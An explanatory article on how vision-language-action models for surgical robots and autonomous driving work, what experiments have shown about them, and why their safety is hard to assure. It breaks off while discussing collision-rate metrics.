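# Safety assurance for surgical robots and self-driving cars controlled by vision-language-action models

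## What is a vision-language-action policy, and what does it mean to assure one?

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs movements for a machine to carry out. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) also requires that the model generate the control commands itself, which excludes a language model that only picks from a set of ready-made skills. Roboticists first built VLA models for arms that sort objects and fold laundry. Researchers have since applied the design to surgical instruments and cars, where a bad movement can injure a patient or a pedestrian.

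Safety assurance means showing, with evidence that other people can check, that a machine's risks are acceptable for a stated use. Engineers have a settled procedure for a braking system or an infusion pump. They write down what the device must do, build it, and test it against what they wrote. This procedure fits a VLA model badly because the model learns its policy (the rule that maps what the machine senses to what it does next) from recorded examples, instead of engineers writing it.

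A surgeon operating through a robot might tell it to grasp a piece of tissue and lift it, to reach what lies underneath. A vision-language-action model receives the endoscope image, the command and the positions of the robot's joints, and outputs a path for the gripper. Schmidgall, Kim and colleagues (2024) proposed a system of this kind in *General-purpose foundation models for increased autonomy in robot-assisted surgery*. The surgeon gives commands as text, and the model carries them out while its confidence stays high and otherwise returns control to the surgeon.

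In the second task, a car on a street with one lane each way comes up behind a parked van. To pass, it must enter the oncoming lane, and the van hides part of the pavement. The command may come from the navigation system or from a passenger. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues) gives "overtake the truck when safe" as a typical instruction. The policy usually outputs a series of waypoints, which a conventional controller turns into steering, throttle and braking.

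### From images and words to movements

Nearly all current VLA models share a three-part template, which *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes. First, a vision encoder cuts each camera image into patches and converts them into a few hundred tokens, which are lists of numbers that a language model can process alongside words. These tokens and the instruction, also converted into tokens, then enter the backbone, a vision-language model already trained on image-text pairs from the web. Open models typically have backbones of 2 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), though *ScaleVLA* (2026) describes a VLA model with 552 billion. Finally, an action module turns the backbone's output into movements.

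VLA models use a pretrained backbone because robot recordings are much scarcer than web pictures. Google DeepMind's RT-2, a VLA model from 2023, could pick out an object to use as a hammer, although no robot dataset had taught it to. Pretraining might likewise help a driving model recognise a van in colours that its driving data never included. However, *Physical AI* points out that a model that interprets an unfamiliar instruction correctly still needs the motor skills to carry it out.

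Action modules come in two main families. The older one divides the range of each movement dimension into bins, usually 256, and predicts bin numbers one after another, as a language model predicts words. This method is simple, but its precision is limited to the width of a bin, which is about 0.4 millimetres for a gripper with a vertical range of 10 centimetres. It also produces long sequences. An arm with seven controlled quantities needs 350 tokens for fifty time steps, unless the sequence is compressed.

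The newer family outputs continuous numbers. A module that produces a single best guess can fail when two different movements are both sensible. For example, a car behind the van can wait or pull out, but a guess between the two leaves it half across the centre line. Diffusion and flow-matching modules avoid this by learning a distribution of movements and drawing one sample from it.

Flow matching works as follows. Let $A$ be a recorded movement sequence, $\epsilon$ a sequence of random noise of the same size, and $\tau$ a number between 0 and 1. Training mixes the two,

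$$A^{\tau} = (1-\tau)\,\epsilon + \tau A,$$

and the network $v_\theta$ learns to predict the direction from noise to recording, given the observation $o$, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\theta(A^{\tau}, \tau, o) - (A - \epsilon) \big\|^2 .$$

In operation there is no recording. The module starts from fresh noise and takes $n$ small steps along the predicted direction:

$$A^{\tau + 1/n} = A^{\tau} + \tfrac{1}{n}\, v_\theta(A^{\tau}, \tau, o).$$

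The prediction starts as an average over many possible movements and narrows towards one of them as the noise shrinks. A diffusion module works similarly, removing noise in stages. *$\pi_0$* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) used ten steps for the robot-arm model that became the reference design, while *ScaleVLA* uses four. The large backbone runs only once per movement sequence because every step reuses its output.

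Because the output depends on sampled noise as well as the scene, the same image and command can lead the car to wait in one run and pull out in the next. A single successful trial is therefore weak evidence that the car would succeed again, even in exactly the same situation.

### Action chunks and the cycle of sensing and acting

VLA models usually output an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements, and the machine executes some or all of it before the model produces another. Chunks make motion smoother, limit the build-up of small errors and let one slow computation cover many time steps.

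The $\pi_0$ model, for example, computes chunks of 50 actions. On robots that take 50 commands a second, the robot carries out 25 of them over half a second without using new camera images. The model then computes another chunk from new images, which takes about 73 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card. $\pi_0$ controls robot arms, but a car with the same timing could take almost 0.6 seconds to respond to a pedestrian who stepped out just after its cameras recorded the scene. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car would travel about eight metres in that time.

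Executing a shorter part of each chunk can make the robot's motion jerky. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, explain that this happens because the robot switches chunks more often, and successive chunks may follow different strategies. One chunk may route the gripper over an obstacle and the next one under it. Their method computes the next chunk while the current one runs. It keeps the actions that the robot is certain to have executed by the time the new chunk is ready, and generates the rest to match. With this method, a two-armed robot lit a match despite delays above 300 milliseconds. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) notes that even when the motion is smooth, the actions carried over from the old chunk were based on an earlier observation and may no longer suit the present one.

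Some information never reaches the model. Most VLA models work from the current frame alone, according to *Physical AI*, although newer designs add memory. A single-frame model has no record of a child who walked behind the van two seconds ago. Cameras also do not measure force, and a gripper-mounted camera often loses its view at the moment of contact, when the lifting robot most needs to measure how hard it is pulling.

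### How a modular system differs

Conventional self-driving software splits the work into perception, localisation, prediction, planning and control. As the car approaches the van, the perception module outputs a list of objects with their positions and speeds. The prediction module estimates where the oncoming car will be in four seconds. The planner applies a rule, such as pulling out only if the gap exceeds a set margin, and the controller follows the resulting path. Engineers can write a requirement for each module and test it on its own. After a failure, they can check the logs to find out whether the software failed to detect the oncoming car or detected it but misjudged the gap.

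A surgical counterpart is the TSolution One, an orthopaedic robot. Its software draws up a plan for the individual patient's anatomy, which a surgeon can examine before any cutting starts. The robot then mills the bone to that plan while the surgeon watches.

A VLA model need not produce any comparable intermediate output between image and movement. Jiang and colleagues observe that end-to-end driving systems are harder to audit for safety because their reasoning is opaque. Some VLA models output a written explanation along with the trajectory, but that text may not reflect the computation behind the movement.

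Modular designs also have weaknesses. Errors in perception pass downstream uncorrected, the interfaces between modules are brittle, and the perception module is often a trained network with many of the same problems as a VLA model. But modularity confines the part that nobody can fully specify, which helps an assessor considerably. In a VLA system, the conventional part shrinks to the motors, brakes and low-level controllers around the model.

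### The vocabulary of safety

A hazard is a condition or behaviour of the system that can lead to harm, such as a gripper pulling harder than the tissue can bear, or a car in the oncoming lane with no room to return. Risk combines the likelihood of that harm with its severity. Hazard analysis for cars also scores controllability, which is how easily someone could still prevent the harm.

Verification checks whether a system meets its written requirements, while validation checks whether a system that meets them is fit for its real use. Suppose a requirement states that the gripper must release within 100 milliseconds of a stop command. Engineers can verify this by timing the release. To validate it, they need to find out whether 100 milliseconds is fast enough for inflamed tissue, and whether release is the right response at all.

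The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. For the car it might be daylight, dry urban streets and speeds up to 50 kilometres an hour. For the surgical robot it would be a particular procedure, with specified instruments, tissue and patients.

A fallback is the simpler behaviour that takes over when the policy can't be trusted, and whether it is safe depends on when it starts. Stopping is the obvious choice, but a car that stops halfway past a van is left in the path of oncoming traffic, and a gripper that freezes while holding tissue under tension keeps pulling on it.

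A safety case combines all of this into an argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It is a type of assurance case, which *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes as a structured, auditable collection of arguments supported by evidence.

### Levels of autonomy

The standard scale for driving is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Surgery has several competing scales. The one below comes from *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (2024), in which Lee, Baker and colleagues graded the robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023. They found no robot at levels 4 or 5, and the wording for those two rows follows the 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*.

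| Level | Driving | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver does all the driving; warnings and momentary interventions may assist | Not on this scale |
| 1 | The system steers or controls speed; the driver does the rest | Robot assistance: the surgeon controls the robot continuously |
| 2 | The system steers and controls speed; the driver supervises throughout | Task autonomy: the robot performs preprogrammed actions for one task |
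| 3 | The system does all the driving within its design domain; a person must take over on request | Conditional autonomy: the robot generates a patient-specific plan and executes it under supervision |
| 4 | The system does all the driving and its own fallback within its design domain | High autonomy: complete procedures with minimal human intervention |
| 5 | As level 4, wherever a human driver could drive | Full autonomy: no human involvement |

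Of the 49 robots in the review, 42 were at level 1, four at level 2 and three at level 3.

Driving and surgical autonomy levels with the same number are not equivalent. At driving level 3, nobody has to watch the road continuously, provided that someone can respond to a request to take over. At surgical level 3, the surgeon does watch. For example, the user of the TSolution One, a level 3 robot, monitors the cutting tool throughout. This supervision is closer to that of driving level 2.

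SAE International assigns levels by the role the design gives to the person and the system, not by how safe the system is. The levels apply to whichever feature is engaged, so the same VLA network could run at level 2 with a supervising driver or at level 4 with none, and the two uses would need very different evidence. Lee and colleagues likewise caution that surgical risk depends on the procedure. The tissue-lifting robot also fits their scale awkwardly, since it performs a single task, as at level 2, but nobody has preprogrammed its movements.

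### Why conventional assurance struggles

Verification needs a specification, and nobody has a complete one for either task. An engineer can state how quickly a brake must slow a car, but the instruction "Grasp the tissue and lift it" leaves open which edge to take, how firmly to hold it, and what to do if the tissue is scarred or starts to bleed. A rule about gaps in traffic covers much of the van problem, but not a van driver who waves the car through or a cyclist coming up behind. Schmidgall and colleagues argue that traditional engineering works through the possible scenarios in advance, whereas surgery requires adapting to events that have never come up before.

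The range of inputs is just as hard to specify. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values. Nearly all the combinations are noise, but no one can specify exactly which ones show streets or abdomens. Language adds to the problem because the instruction itself can be dangerous. Yu and colleagues give the example of a car that obeys an order to reverse without adequately assessing the situation. A safe policy has to refuse some commands, and whether it should obey a particular command may depend on what the cameras show.

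A vision-language-action policy learns its behaviour from data. Black, Brown and their co-authors trained the 3.3 billion parameters of $\pi_0$ on more than 10,000 hours of robot data. A reviewer cannot find out how the model handles a slipping grasp by reading a line of code. If a driving model passes vans too closely, its developers cannot simply raise a clearance threshold inside the network. They have to change the data or the training, and the new parameters may alter the model's behaviour in other situations.

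The quality of the recorded demonstrations also limits what the policy can learn by imitating them. Polished demonstrations contain few mistakes, so they provide few examples of how to recover from one. A small error can move the gripper to a position that never occurred in the demonstrations. The next image is then unlike the training images, and the next error may be larger.

An open-loop test compares a policy's predicted movements with a recording and never carries them out. It can make the policy look safer than it is because it covers only situations that the human demonstrator reached. A closed-loop test carries the movements out and lets their consequences accumulate, but it needs a real setting or a convincing simulator. Simulation is a weak option for the tissue task, since Schmidgall and colleagues judged that it could not match the physical and visual complexity of living tissue.

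## What have learned surgical policies been shown to do?

By December 2026, learned policies had picked up suture needles, tied knots, sawn artificial bone to shape, and clipped and cut the tubes of a pig's gallbladder. Almost all of this took place on silicone, meat or organs outside the body. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, and the highest came from systems built for one narrow task.

### Grasping

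Many surgical robot tasks start with grasping something, such as a needle, a piece of gauze or a fold of tissue. Lin, Li and Au (2025), in *Visuomotor Grasping with World Models for Surgical Robots*, explain why this is harder than picking up household objects. A surgical gripper has to be accurate to within millimetres, whereas a household gripper can be a centimetre off. A suture needle is only about 1 millimetre thick, and the objects to be grasped fill roughly 1% of the endoscope image. Tissue also changes shape when the gripper touches it, so software cannot simply match it against a stored model.

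The da Vinci, a widely used surgical robot made by Intuitive, also measures its own position poorly because the cable mechanism that drives its instruments has slack and lag. An ordinary robot arm can calculate where its gripper is from its joint angles. On a da Vinci, that calculation may be too inaccurate for picking up a needle, so a policy has to track both the gripper and the target in camera images. These images normally come from one endoscope with two lenses. Cameras on the instruments would give a closer view, but they need larger incisions and blood obscures them more easily.

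Lin and colleagues built GASv2 (Grasp Anything for Surgery) to work within these limits. It attempts the same physical task as the tissue-lifting robot, but it isn't a VLA model because it takes no language instructions.

At the start of each run, a person clicks about twice on the gripper and twice on the target in the first camera image. One network then tracks the outlines of both objects through the video, while another estimates depth by comparing the views from the two lenses. The software redraws the objects as if the light rays from them ran parallel, which keeps their size constant as they move towards or away from the camera. It also enlarges the area around the gripper. The policy receives the result as a 64-by-64-pixel image.

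The policy learned in simulation with the help of a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. The world model trained on recorded attempts, and the policy then trained on the world model's predictions. A successful grasp adds 1 point to the score. A failed grasp subtracts 0.1, leaving the workspace or sinking too low subtracts 0.01, and every ordinary step subtracts 0.001, which encourages speed. The score does not depend on how hard the gripper squeezes or pulls. Lin and colleagues also varied the camera angle, object size and image blur during training, so that a real endoscope image would amount to one more variation.

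On the real robot, the learned policy controls only the last part of the approach. The gripper first waits a few steps while the world model gathers observations. A conventional controller then brings it close to the target, and the policy takes over, choosing among nine small movements. To protect the tissue underneath, the gripper rises by 30 millimetres if it sinks too low relative to the target.

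GASv2 succeeded in 75% of 40 attempts on a flat silicone pad and 65% of 40 on a stepped one. On a pig's stomach outside the body, it had 20 attempts at each object and picked up gauze in 95% of them, a sponge in 90%, thread in 70%, a needle in 65% and the stomach tissue itself in 55%. Lin and colleagues suspect that the tissue was hardest because it looks so much like its background.

The experiments also included deliberate disturbances. On silicone, the success rate was 55% when a motor moved the target back and forth by up to 2 centimetres, and 60% to 65% with errors added to the camera calibration, the commands or the image. On the stomach, it was 55% both with the needle partly under blood and with the needle partly stuck in the stomach wall, compared with 65% without disturbances. The difference is two attempts in 20, so these tests can't show whether blood has a small or large effect.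 The controller also made only about one decision a second, which is slow for tissue that moves with breathing and heartbeat.

An attempt counted as a success if the gripper still held the object after lifting it 30 millimetres. This is a sensible test for a needle, but pulling tissue attached to a patient that far might cause injury, and the attempt would still count as a success regardless of the tension.

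In one of their comparisons, removing the short wait at the start raised the success rate in simulation from 54% to 62% but lowered it on the real robot by 40 percentage points. A developer who chose between the two versions by their simulated scores would have picked the one that did worse on the real robot.

### Vision-language-action models in a simulated abdomen

In *SurgVLA-Bench*, Sun, He and colleagues (2026) tested four VLA models on eight simulated keyhole-surgery tasks. OpenVLA outputs movements as bin numbers, while $\pi_0$, its successor $\pi_{0.5}$ and the much smaller SmolVLA use flow matching. Each model attempted each task 50 times, with a limit of 100 or 150 steps.

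| Task | OpenVLA | $\pi_0$ | $\pi_{0.5}$ | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up gauze | 36% | 76% | 78% | 0% |
| Pick up a needle | 2% | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| Touch a site to cauterise it | 76% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pick up gauze among other objects | 8% | 0% | 36% | 0% |
| Pick up a needle among other objects | 2% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| Clip the correct vessel segment | 72% | 6% | 14% | 10% |
| Move an object to a set place | 0% | 56% | 12% | 0% |
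| Place gauze on a bleeding site | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

No model picked up a needle more than one time in ten. Only one of the 200 attempts to place gauze on a bleeding site succeeded. OpenVLA was good at finding the right place on an organ but often failed to close its gripper properly. The $\pi$ models gripped gauze well but did badly on tasks that involved organs. Sun and colleagues attributed those poor results to the lack of anatomy in the models' pretraining data.

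The models' sensitivity to wording is a particular concern for a robot that takes orders from a surgeon. When Sun and colleagues replaced "pick up" with "lift", $\pi_{0.5}$ did worse at picking up gauze. More detailed instructions also made it worse, although a surgeon would naturally expect a more explicit command to be safer. Its performance dropped further when the training instructions included clarifications such as "pick up the gauze, not the needle".

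These scores probably understate what the models could do. Sun and colleagues adapted them by training a small set of added parameters on only about a hundred demonstrations per task. SmolVLA never picked up the gauze after training on several tasks together, but it succeeded 82% of the time after training on that task alone.

The benchmark makes grasping easier than it would be in reality. Its physics engine handles soft objects poorly, so Sun and colleagues replaced contact physics with a rule that attaches an object to the gripper when position and motion meet set conditions. The simulation can therefore show whether a gripper reached the right place, but it offers little evidence about slipping or tearing.

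### Suturing with GR00T-H

General-purpose VLA models had also done poorly at real suturing. Nelson, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Open-H-Embodiment*, blamed a shortage of surgical data. With more than 50 institutions, they assembled 780 hours of video paired with recordings of robot movement, from 20 types of robot. The largest earlier dataset of this kind held about 20 hours. Of the 780 hours, 499 come from operations on people, nearly all recorded on one robot model, CMR Surgical's Versius.

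GR00T-H is a version of GR00T-N1.6, NVIDIA's general-purpose VLA model with 3 billion parameters, that was trained further on 601 hours of this material. It outputs movements relative to the gripper's current position. It has a separate final layer for each robot configuration, because cables stretch and wear differently from one machine to the next.

In the main test, GR00T-H, fine-tuned on about six hours of suturing demonstrations, made 20 attempts at a complete stitch in a silicone pad. It picked up the needle and passed it between grippers in all 20 attempts, drove the needle through the pad in 12, and finished the stitch, including the knot, in five. Three other models finished no stitches: a model built on video prediction, the original GR00T-N1.6, and ACT, a smaller policy trained only on the suturing data.

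Surgical training data evidently helped, though ACT's score of zero may partly reflect changes in the equipment. The instruments wore and the team replaced cameras during the evaluation period, and ACT scored below its own earlier published results. GR00T-H seems to have been less affected by these changes. But when Nelson and colleagues changed the wound and the lighting, GR00T-H's average success on separately tested stages was 54%, compared with about 73% in the familiar set-up.

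The best-known figure from this work, 64% success over a 29-step suturing sequence, comes from a different experiment, in which Nelson and colleagues tested each step separately, ten times, on benchtop skin-on pork belly. GR00T-H succeeded in all ten attempts at picking up the needle and at each of the three knot-tying steps. It opened the wound in four of ten attempts, and it succeeded in two of ten attempts at one suture-cutting step and three of ten at the other.

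The 64% figure is the average success rate of a single step, not the share of sutures the robot completed. If each step succeeds or fails independently and the robot gets one try at each, multiplying the success rates of just ten of the harder steps already gives a rough estimate of one complete suture in 4,500 attempts. A real system could improve those odds considerably by retrying missed grasps, but it couldn't undo a cut in the wrong place.

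*SurgVIL* (August 2026) measures the gap between silicone and tissue more directly. GR00T-H completed a needle task in 19 of 20 attempts on a suture pad, 8 of 20 on pig liver and gallbladder, and 4 of 20 on chicken breast with fake blood. Doubling the robot training data did not improve these results, which were then 18, 5 and 4. Adding the same amount of data from openly available surgical videos gave 17, 10 and 7.

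The benefit of the videos was clearer on a gallbladder task. Without them, GR00T-H succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts on an artificial gallbladder and 4 of 20 on normal tissue outside the body. With them, it succeeded in 14 of 20 and 11 of 20. A high score on silicone is therefore weak evidence of how a policy will do on tissue, and more recordings help only if they add the right kind of variety.

Nelson and colleagues report that GR00T-H cannot detect or respond to tearing tissue, instrument failure or patient movement, and that it was trained mostly on successful demonstrations. They conclude that animal experiments must come before any use in humans.

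### Cutting bone with a restricted vocabulary

Bone is easier for a robot to work on than soft tissue because it keeps its shape and a surgeon can fix markers to it for a camera to track. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used both properties in *ArthroCut*, a VLA model for knee replacement, where the robot makes six flat cuts so that an implant will fit. They trained a vision-language model with 32 billion parameters on recordings of 21 patients' operations. Its inputs are scans from before surgery, live colour and depth images, the tracked positions of the bones and the saw, and the robot's joint measurements.

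ArthroCut is unusual in that its model outputs commands in a small action grammar with three main words, MOVE, ALIGN and CUT, each followed by numbers from a fixed set of values. As the model generates commands, the software blocks any that would break the rules, such as a CUT before a valid ALIGN or a command with values that the current state or the surgical plan excludes.

An assessor can read such a command and write a test for it, which is much harder with a stream of joint movements. But the grammar governs only the order and range of the commands, so if a tracking marker slips, a grammatical CUT could still go into the wrong part of the bone. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the system is sensitive to lost markers and drifting sensors.

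Lu and colleagues ran the full sequence of six cuts seven times on a bench with artificial bone. Four of the cuts succeeded in all seven runs, while the tibial cut and the posterior chamfer, an angled cut on the femur, each succeeded in four, for a total of 36 successful cuts out of 42 (86%). A patient needs all six cuts to succeed, which happened in at most four of the seven runs. When the team fitted an implant afterwards, a small gap remained at the tibia.

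The definition of success for a whole run is also lenient. The cut surfaces must lie within 1.5 millimetres of the plan on average across the six planes, so several accurate cuts can offset a bad one.

The live measurements improved performance far more than the scans did. The basic model succeeded 5% of the time. Adding the scans raised this to 12%, while adding the live measurements instead (tracking, images and robot state) raised it to 68%. Soft tissue has no ready equivalent of a marker screwed into bone, so this result may not carry over to abdominal surgery. The bench model also left out the ligaments and blood vessels around the knee, which a saw can injure even when it cuts a flat surface.

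### Clipping and cutting a gallbladder's ducts

The most complete demonstration so far came a year earlier, in *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It automated one phase of gallbladder removal, a common keyhole operation. The robot clipped and cut the duct and artery that connect the gallbladder to the body, but did not separate the gallbladder from the liver.

SRT-H consists of two policies. The upper policy generates a short instruction from camera images, and the lower policy turns that instruction into movement. The upper policy can generate the next task or a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a flag determines which of the two the lower policy receives. A surgeon can read these instructions and could in principle replace one with a spoken instruction.

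According to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the team trained the system on about 18,000 demonstrations from more than 30 pig gallbladders. The public dataset *ImitateCholec*, which covers the same phase on a similar scale, contains roughly 20 hours of recordings. In some demonstrations, the operator began by deliberately missing a grasp or misaligning the grippers and then showed how to recover, which provided examples of recovery that polished demonstrations lack.

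Kim and colleagues then ran SRT-H on eight gallbladders outside the body that it had not seen before. It completed all 17 tasks in the phase on each gallbladder without human intervention. The Independent reported that the robot also coped with different starting positions and with blood-like dyes that changed the look of the tissue.

Axel Krieger, one of the senior researchers, told Science Friday that the team ran the robot "quite slow so we can intervene if something happens". In a small comparison with one surgeon, the robot was slower but moved more smoothly.

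Eight successes are too few to establish a low failure rate, and the robot made mistakes during the procedures. ZME Science reported that it corrected itself about six times per procedure, or nearly 50 times across the eight gallbladders. In one case, the clip applier was heading for both tubes at once before the upper policy redirected it to one. Recovering from such errors is a strength, but the outcome depended on the upper policy noticing each serious error in time, and the number of completed procedures doesn't show how close any of them came to failing.

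SRT-H's 8 out of 8 and GR00T-H's 4 out of 20 on gallbladder tissue are not directly comparable, because the tasks and training differed. But together they suggest that an assessor can learn very little from a model's name or general design. Each result is evidence about one trained policy doing one task on one kind of tissue.

### What the trials measured

| System | Setting | Trials and results | Who could intervene | Damage, force or near misses |
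|---|---|---|---|---|
| GASv2, Lin and colleagues | Simulation, silicone, ex vivo pig stomach | Needle on stomach: 13 of 20. Stomach tissue: 11 of 20 | A person marks the target; no later role reported | Not scored |
| Four VLA models, Sun and colleagues | Simulation | 50 per model and task; 0% to 78% | Not applicable | Not scored |
| GR00T-H, Nelson and colleagues | Silicone pad, ex vivo pork belly | Full stitches: 5 of 20. Single steps on pork: 64% of 290 | Not reported in the main results | Main results score success only |
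| ArthroCut, Lu and colleagues | Artificial bone on a bench | 7 runs; 36 of 42 cuts | Not reported | Distance from planned surface; no soft tissue present |
| SRT-H, Kim and colleagues | Ex vivo pig gallbladders | 8 of 8 | The research team, which did not need to | Corrections counted; headline results give no force or damage figures |

The last column matters most for a safety argument, but it is nearly empty. A robot can finish a stitch but tear the wound edge, or lift tissue successfully but stretch a vessel behind it. The closest results to a measure of surgical quality and a record of near misses are, respectively, ArthroCut's surface error and SRT-H's corrections. The most direct evidence for the instruction to grasp tissue and lift it comes from GASv2, which succeeded in 11 of 20 attempts on a dead stomach, with no measurement of force.

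Better measurements look feasible. In September 2026, Intuitive announced that its da Vinci 5 had received European clearance for force feedback (Nordqvist, 2026, *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*). Researchers with access to such instruments could record the force on the tissue in every trial. They could also have surgeons inspect the tissue without knowing whether a person or a policy had operated on it.

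### Living animals and patients

Autonomous robots have operated on living animals, but mostly with other kinds of software. Lu and colleagues cite the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), which sutured soft tissue in a living body under supervision in 2016 and joined sections of pig bowel in 2022. According to The Independent, STAR needed specially marked tissue and followed a rigid plan, so its results can't substitute for evidence about a VLA model.

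In 2025, Long and colleagues, whose work Nelson and colleagues cite, used robot learning to retract tissue and pack gauze in vivo (in a living body). These are short tasks, but retraction is very close to the lifting example, and living tissue bleeds and moves in ways that pork belly does not. ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (July 2026) describes surgeries that were a first because the robots were humanoid. That does not by itself show that a learned policy chose the movements.

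No surgical VLA model appears to have been trialled on a human patient by early December 2026. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a systematic review covering studies up to March 2026, describes the broader evidence on learned surgical autonomy as fragmented across simulation benchmarks, single-task demonstrations and limited clinical studies. Nordqvist wrote in September that surgeons still control operations in hospitals.

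Trials of more autonomous robots may come first in the treatment of stroke. In August 2026 the US Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) awarded contracts to seven teams under its Autonomous Interventions and Robotics programme. The contracts are worth up to $175.3 million in total over five years, according to Endovascular Today (2026). Some teams are developing robots that perform part or all of a procedure, and others are working on microscopic robots. The agency expects demonstrations of autonomous capabilities after 24 months and fully autonomous interventions after 60, around August 2031. According to MedTech Dive, the recipients include Siemens Healthineers, with Stryker as its partner, the start-up Magnendo, and the University of California, San Diego.

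The main target is thrombectomy, in which a doctor threads a thin tube through the blood vessels to remove a clot from the brain. ARPA-H estimates that only 12% of the 335,000 eligible US patients receive it each year, and that more than half of Americans live over an hour from a hospital that can perform it. According to the agency, every ten minutes of delay adds 39 days of disability.

A trial would have to compare a surgical robot with the care available where it is used. For a suturing robot in a well-staffed hospital, the alternative is a surgeon who is already in the room. A stroke robot in a remote hospital might replace a long ambulance ride or no treatment, so patients could benefit even if it performed somewhat worse than a specialist. Remoteness also makes supervision harder, since the nearest person able to complete the procedure by hand could be an hour away when the robot stops.

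## How well do these models plan driving trajectories?

Driving researchers have far more data to work with than surgical ones. The chip maker NVIDIA trained its newest driving VLA model on about 115,000 hours of video, according to the model card, *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026). Nelson and colleagues assembled 780 hours for surgery. In simulation, the best driving models now complete about seven in ten short test routes without an infraction. But some of the most widely quoted scores are weak evidence of whether a path is safe.

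### From camera images to a path

Alpamayo is NVIDIA's family of open VLA models for driving. Alpamayo 2 Super, released in August 2026, combines a 32-billion-parameter backbone with a 2.3-billion-parameter action module. It takes in four recent frames from each of up to seven cameras, the car's recent motion, and text such as a navigation instruction.

The model first writes a short explanation, which NVIDIA calls a Chain of Causation. Each explanation in the training data names a driving decision from a fixed list and ties it to something already visible in the scene. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on the first version, lists briefly crossing the lane line to get around an obstruction as one of these decisions. For the parked van, the explanation should therefore name that manoeuvre and give a reason, such as a blocked lane and a clear road ahead.

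The action module then produces the path by flow matching. As *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains, it reads the backbone's stored internal state, which covers the images, the prompt and the explanation, and turns random noise into accelerations and curvatures. Curvature measures how sharply the car turns. There are 64 pairs of these values, one for every tenth of a second. Given the car's speed $v$ and heading $\theta$, each acceleration $a$ and curvature $\kappa$ determine the next speed and heading:

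$$v_{i+1} = v_i + a_i\,\Delta t, \qquad \theta_{i+1} = \theta_i + \kappa_i v_i\,\Delta t + \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa_i a_i\,\Delta t^2 .$$

The software calculates each new position by assuming the car travels for a tenth of a second at the average of its old and new velocities. This produces 64 waypoints covering 6.4 seconds. NVIDIA chose this method because models trained on raw positions were sensitive to sensor noise. It also rules out paths that no car could drive, such as a sudden jump sideways, but the equations still allow a path into the back of the van.

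SimLingo (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a much smaller model, with about one billion parameters and a single front camera. It outputs two sets of waypoints. Path waypoints, spaced one metre apart, show where the car should go, and speed waypoints, spaced a quarter of a second apart, show how fast it should travel. Two PID controllers, which correct an error according to its size, its history and its rate of change, convert the waypoints into steering and acceleration.

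The separate path helps when the car is waiting behind the van, because the speed waypoints bunch up at one spot and give no direction. The path waypoints can still lead around the van. In a simpler version of SimLingo, using both sets instead of speed waypoints alone raised the driving score by 40% and eliminated collisions with stationary objects.

The controller can matter as much as the model. Renz and colleagues retrained an older driving model on their own data and then tuned its controller. The tuning raised the model's driving score from 45.65 to 63.45 and its success rate from 19% to 38%. A test result therefore applies to a particular combination of policy, controller and vehicle, and an assessor can't assume it will hold for another car.

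Evidence that written reasoning improves the planned path is mixed. On difficult recorded scenes, training a small Alpamayo model to write explanations reduced its error from 0.994 to 0.868 metres. SimLingo also writes a commentary before it plans, but Renz and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement in its driving. Writing the explanation also takes time, accounting for 70 of the 99 milliseconds of total computing time that *Alpamayo-R1* reports on a workstation graphics card. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about a metre in 70 milliseconds.

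### What displacement error misses

Displacement error is the average distance between the positions a model predicts and the positions in a recording. For $T$ waypoints, with $\hat p_i$ the predicted position and $p_i$ the recorded one,

$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \lVert \hat p_i - p_i \rVert .$$

Suppose the recorded driver passed the van with 80 centimetres to spare. A model predicts the same path, except that it runs one metre closer for the 1.2 seconds alongside the van, so the car hits it. Twelve of the 64 waypoints are a metre off and the rest are exact, so the displacement error is 12/64, or about 0.19 metres. That is roughly a fifth of Alpamayo 2 Super's average on difficult scenes.

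A safe prediction can also score very badly. Suppose the recorded driver had stopped behind the van and then pulled out, accelerating at 1.5 metres per second squared. A predicted trajectory that kept the car waiting would be about 10 metres off on average, although waiting might be sensible.

NVIDIA usually reports a more lenient version, minADE₆, in which the model produces six trajectories and only the one closest to the recording counts. The other five could hit the van without affecting the score. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026), which examined NVIDIA's released code, notes that the model generates only one trajectory by default. For a small version of Alpamayo-R1, the closest of the six trajectories was 0.955 metres from the recording on average. In a separate evaluation, the most likely trajectory was 2.12 metres away.

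### Collisions, routes and composite scores

The collision rate, the share of test runs in which the car hits something, measures safety more directly, but it depends on how other road users behave in the test. If they follow a recording, an oncoming driver won't brake when the car pulls out, and a driver behind won't brake when it stops.

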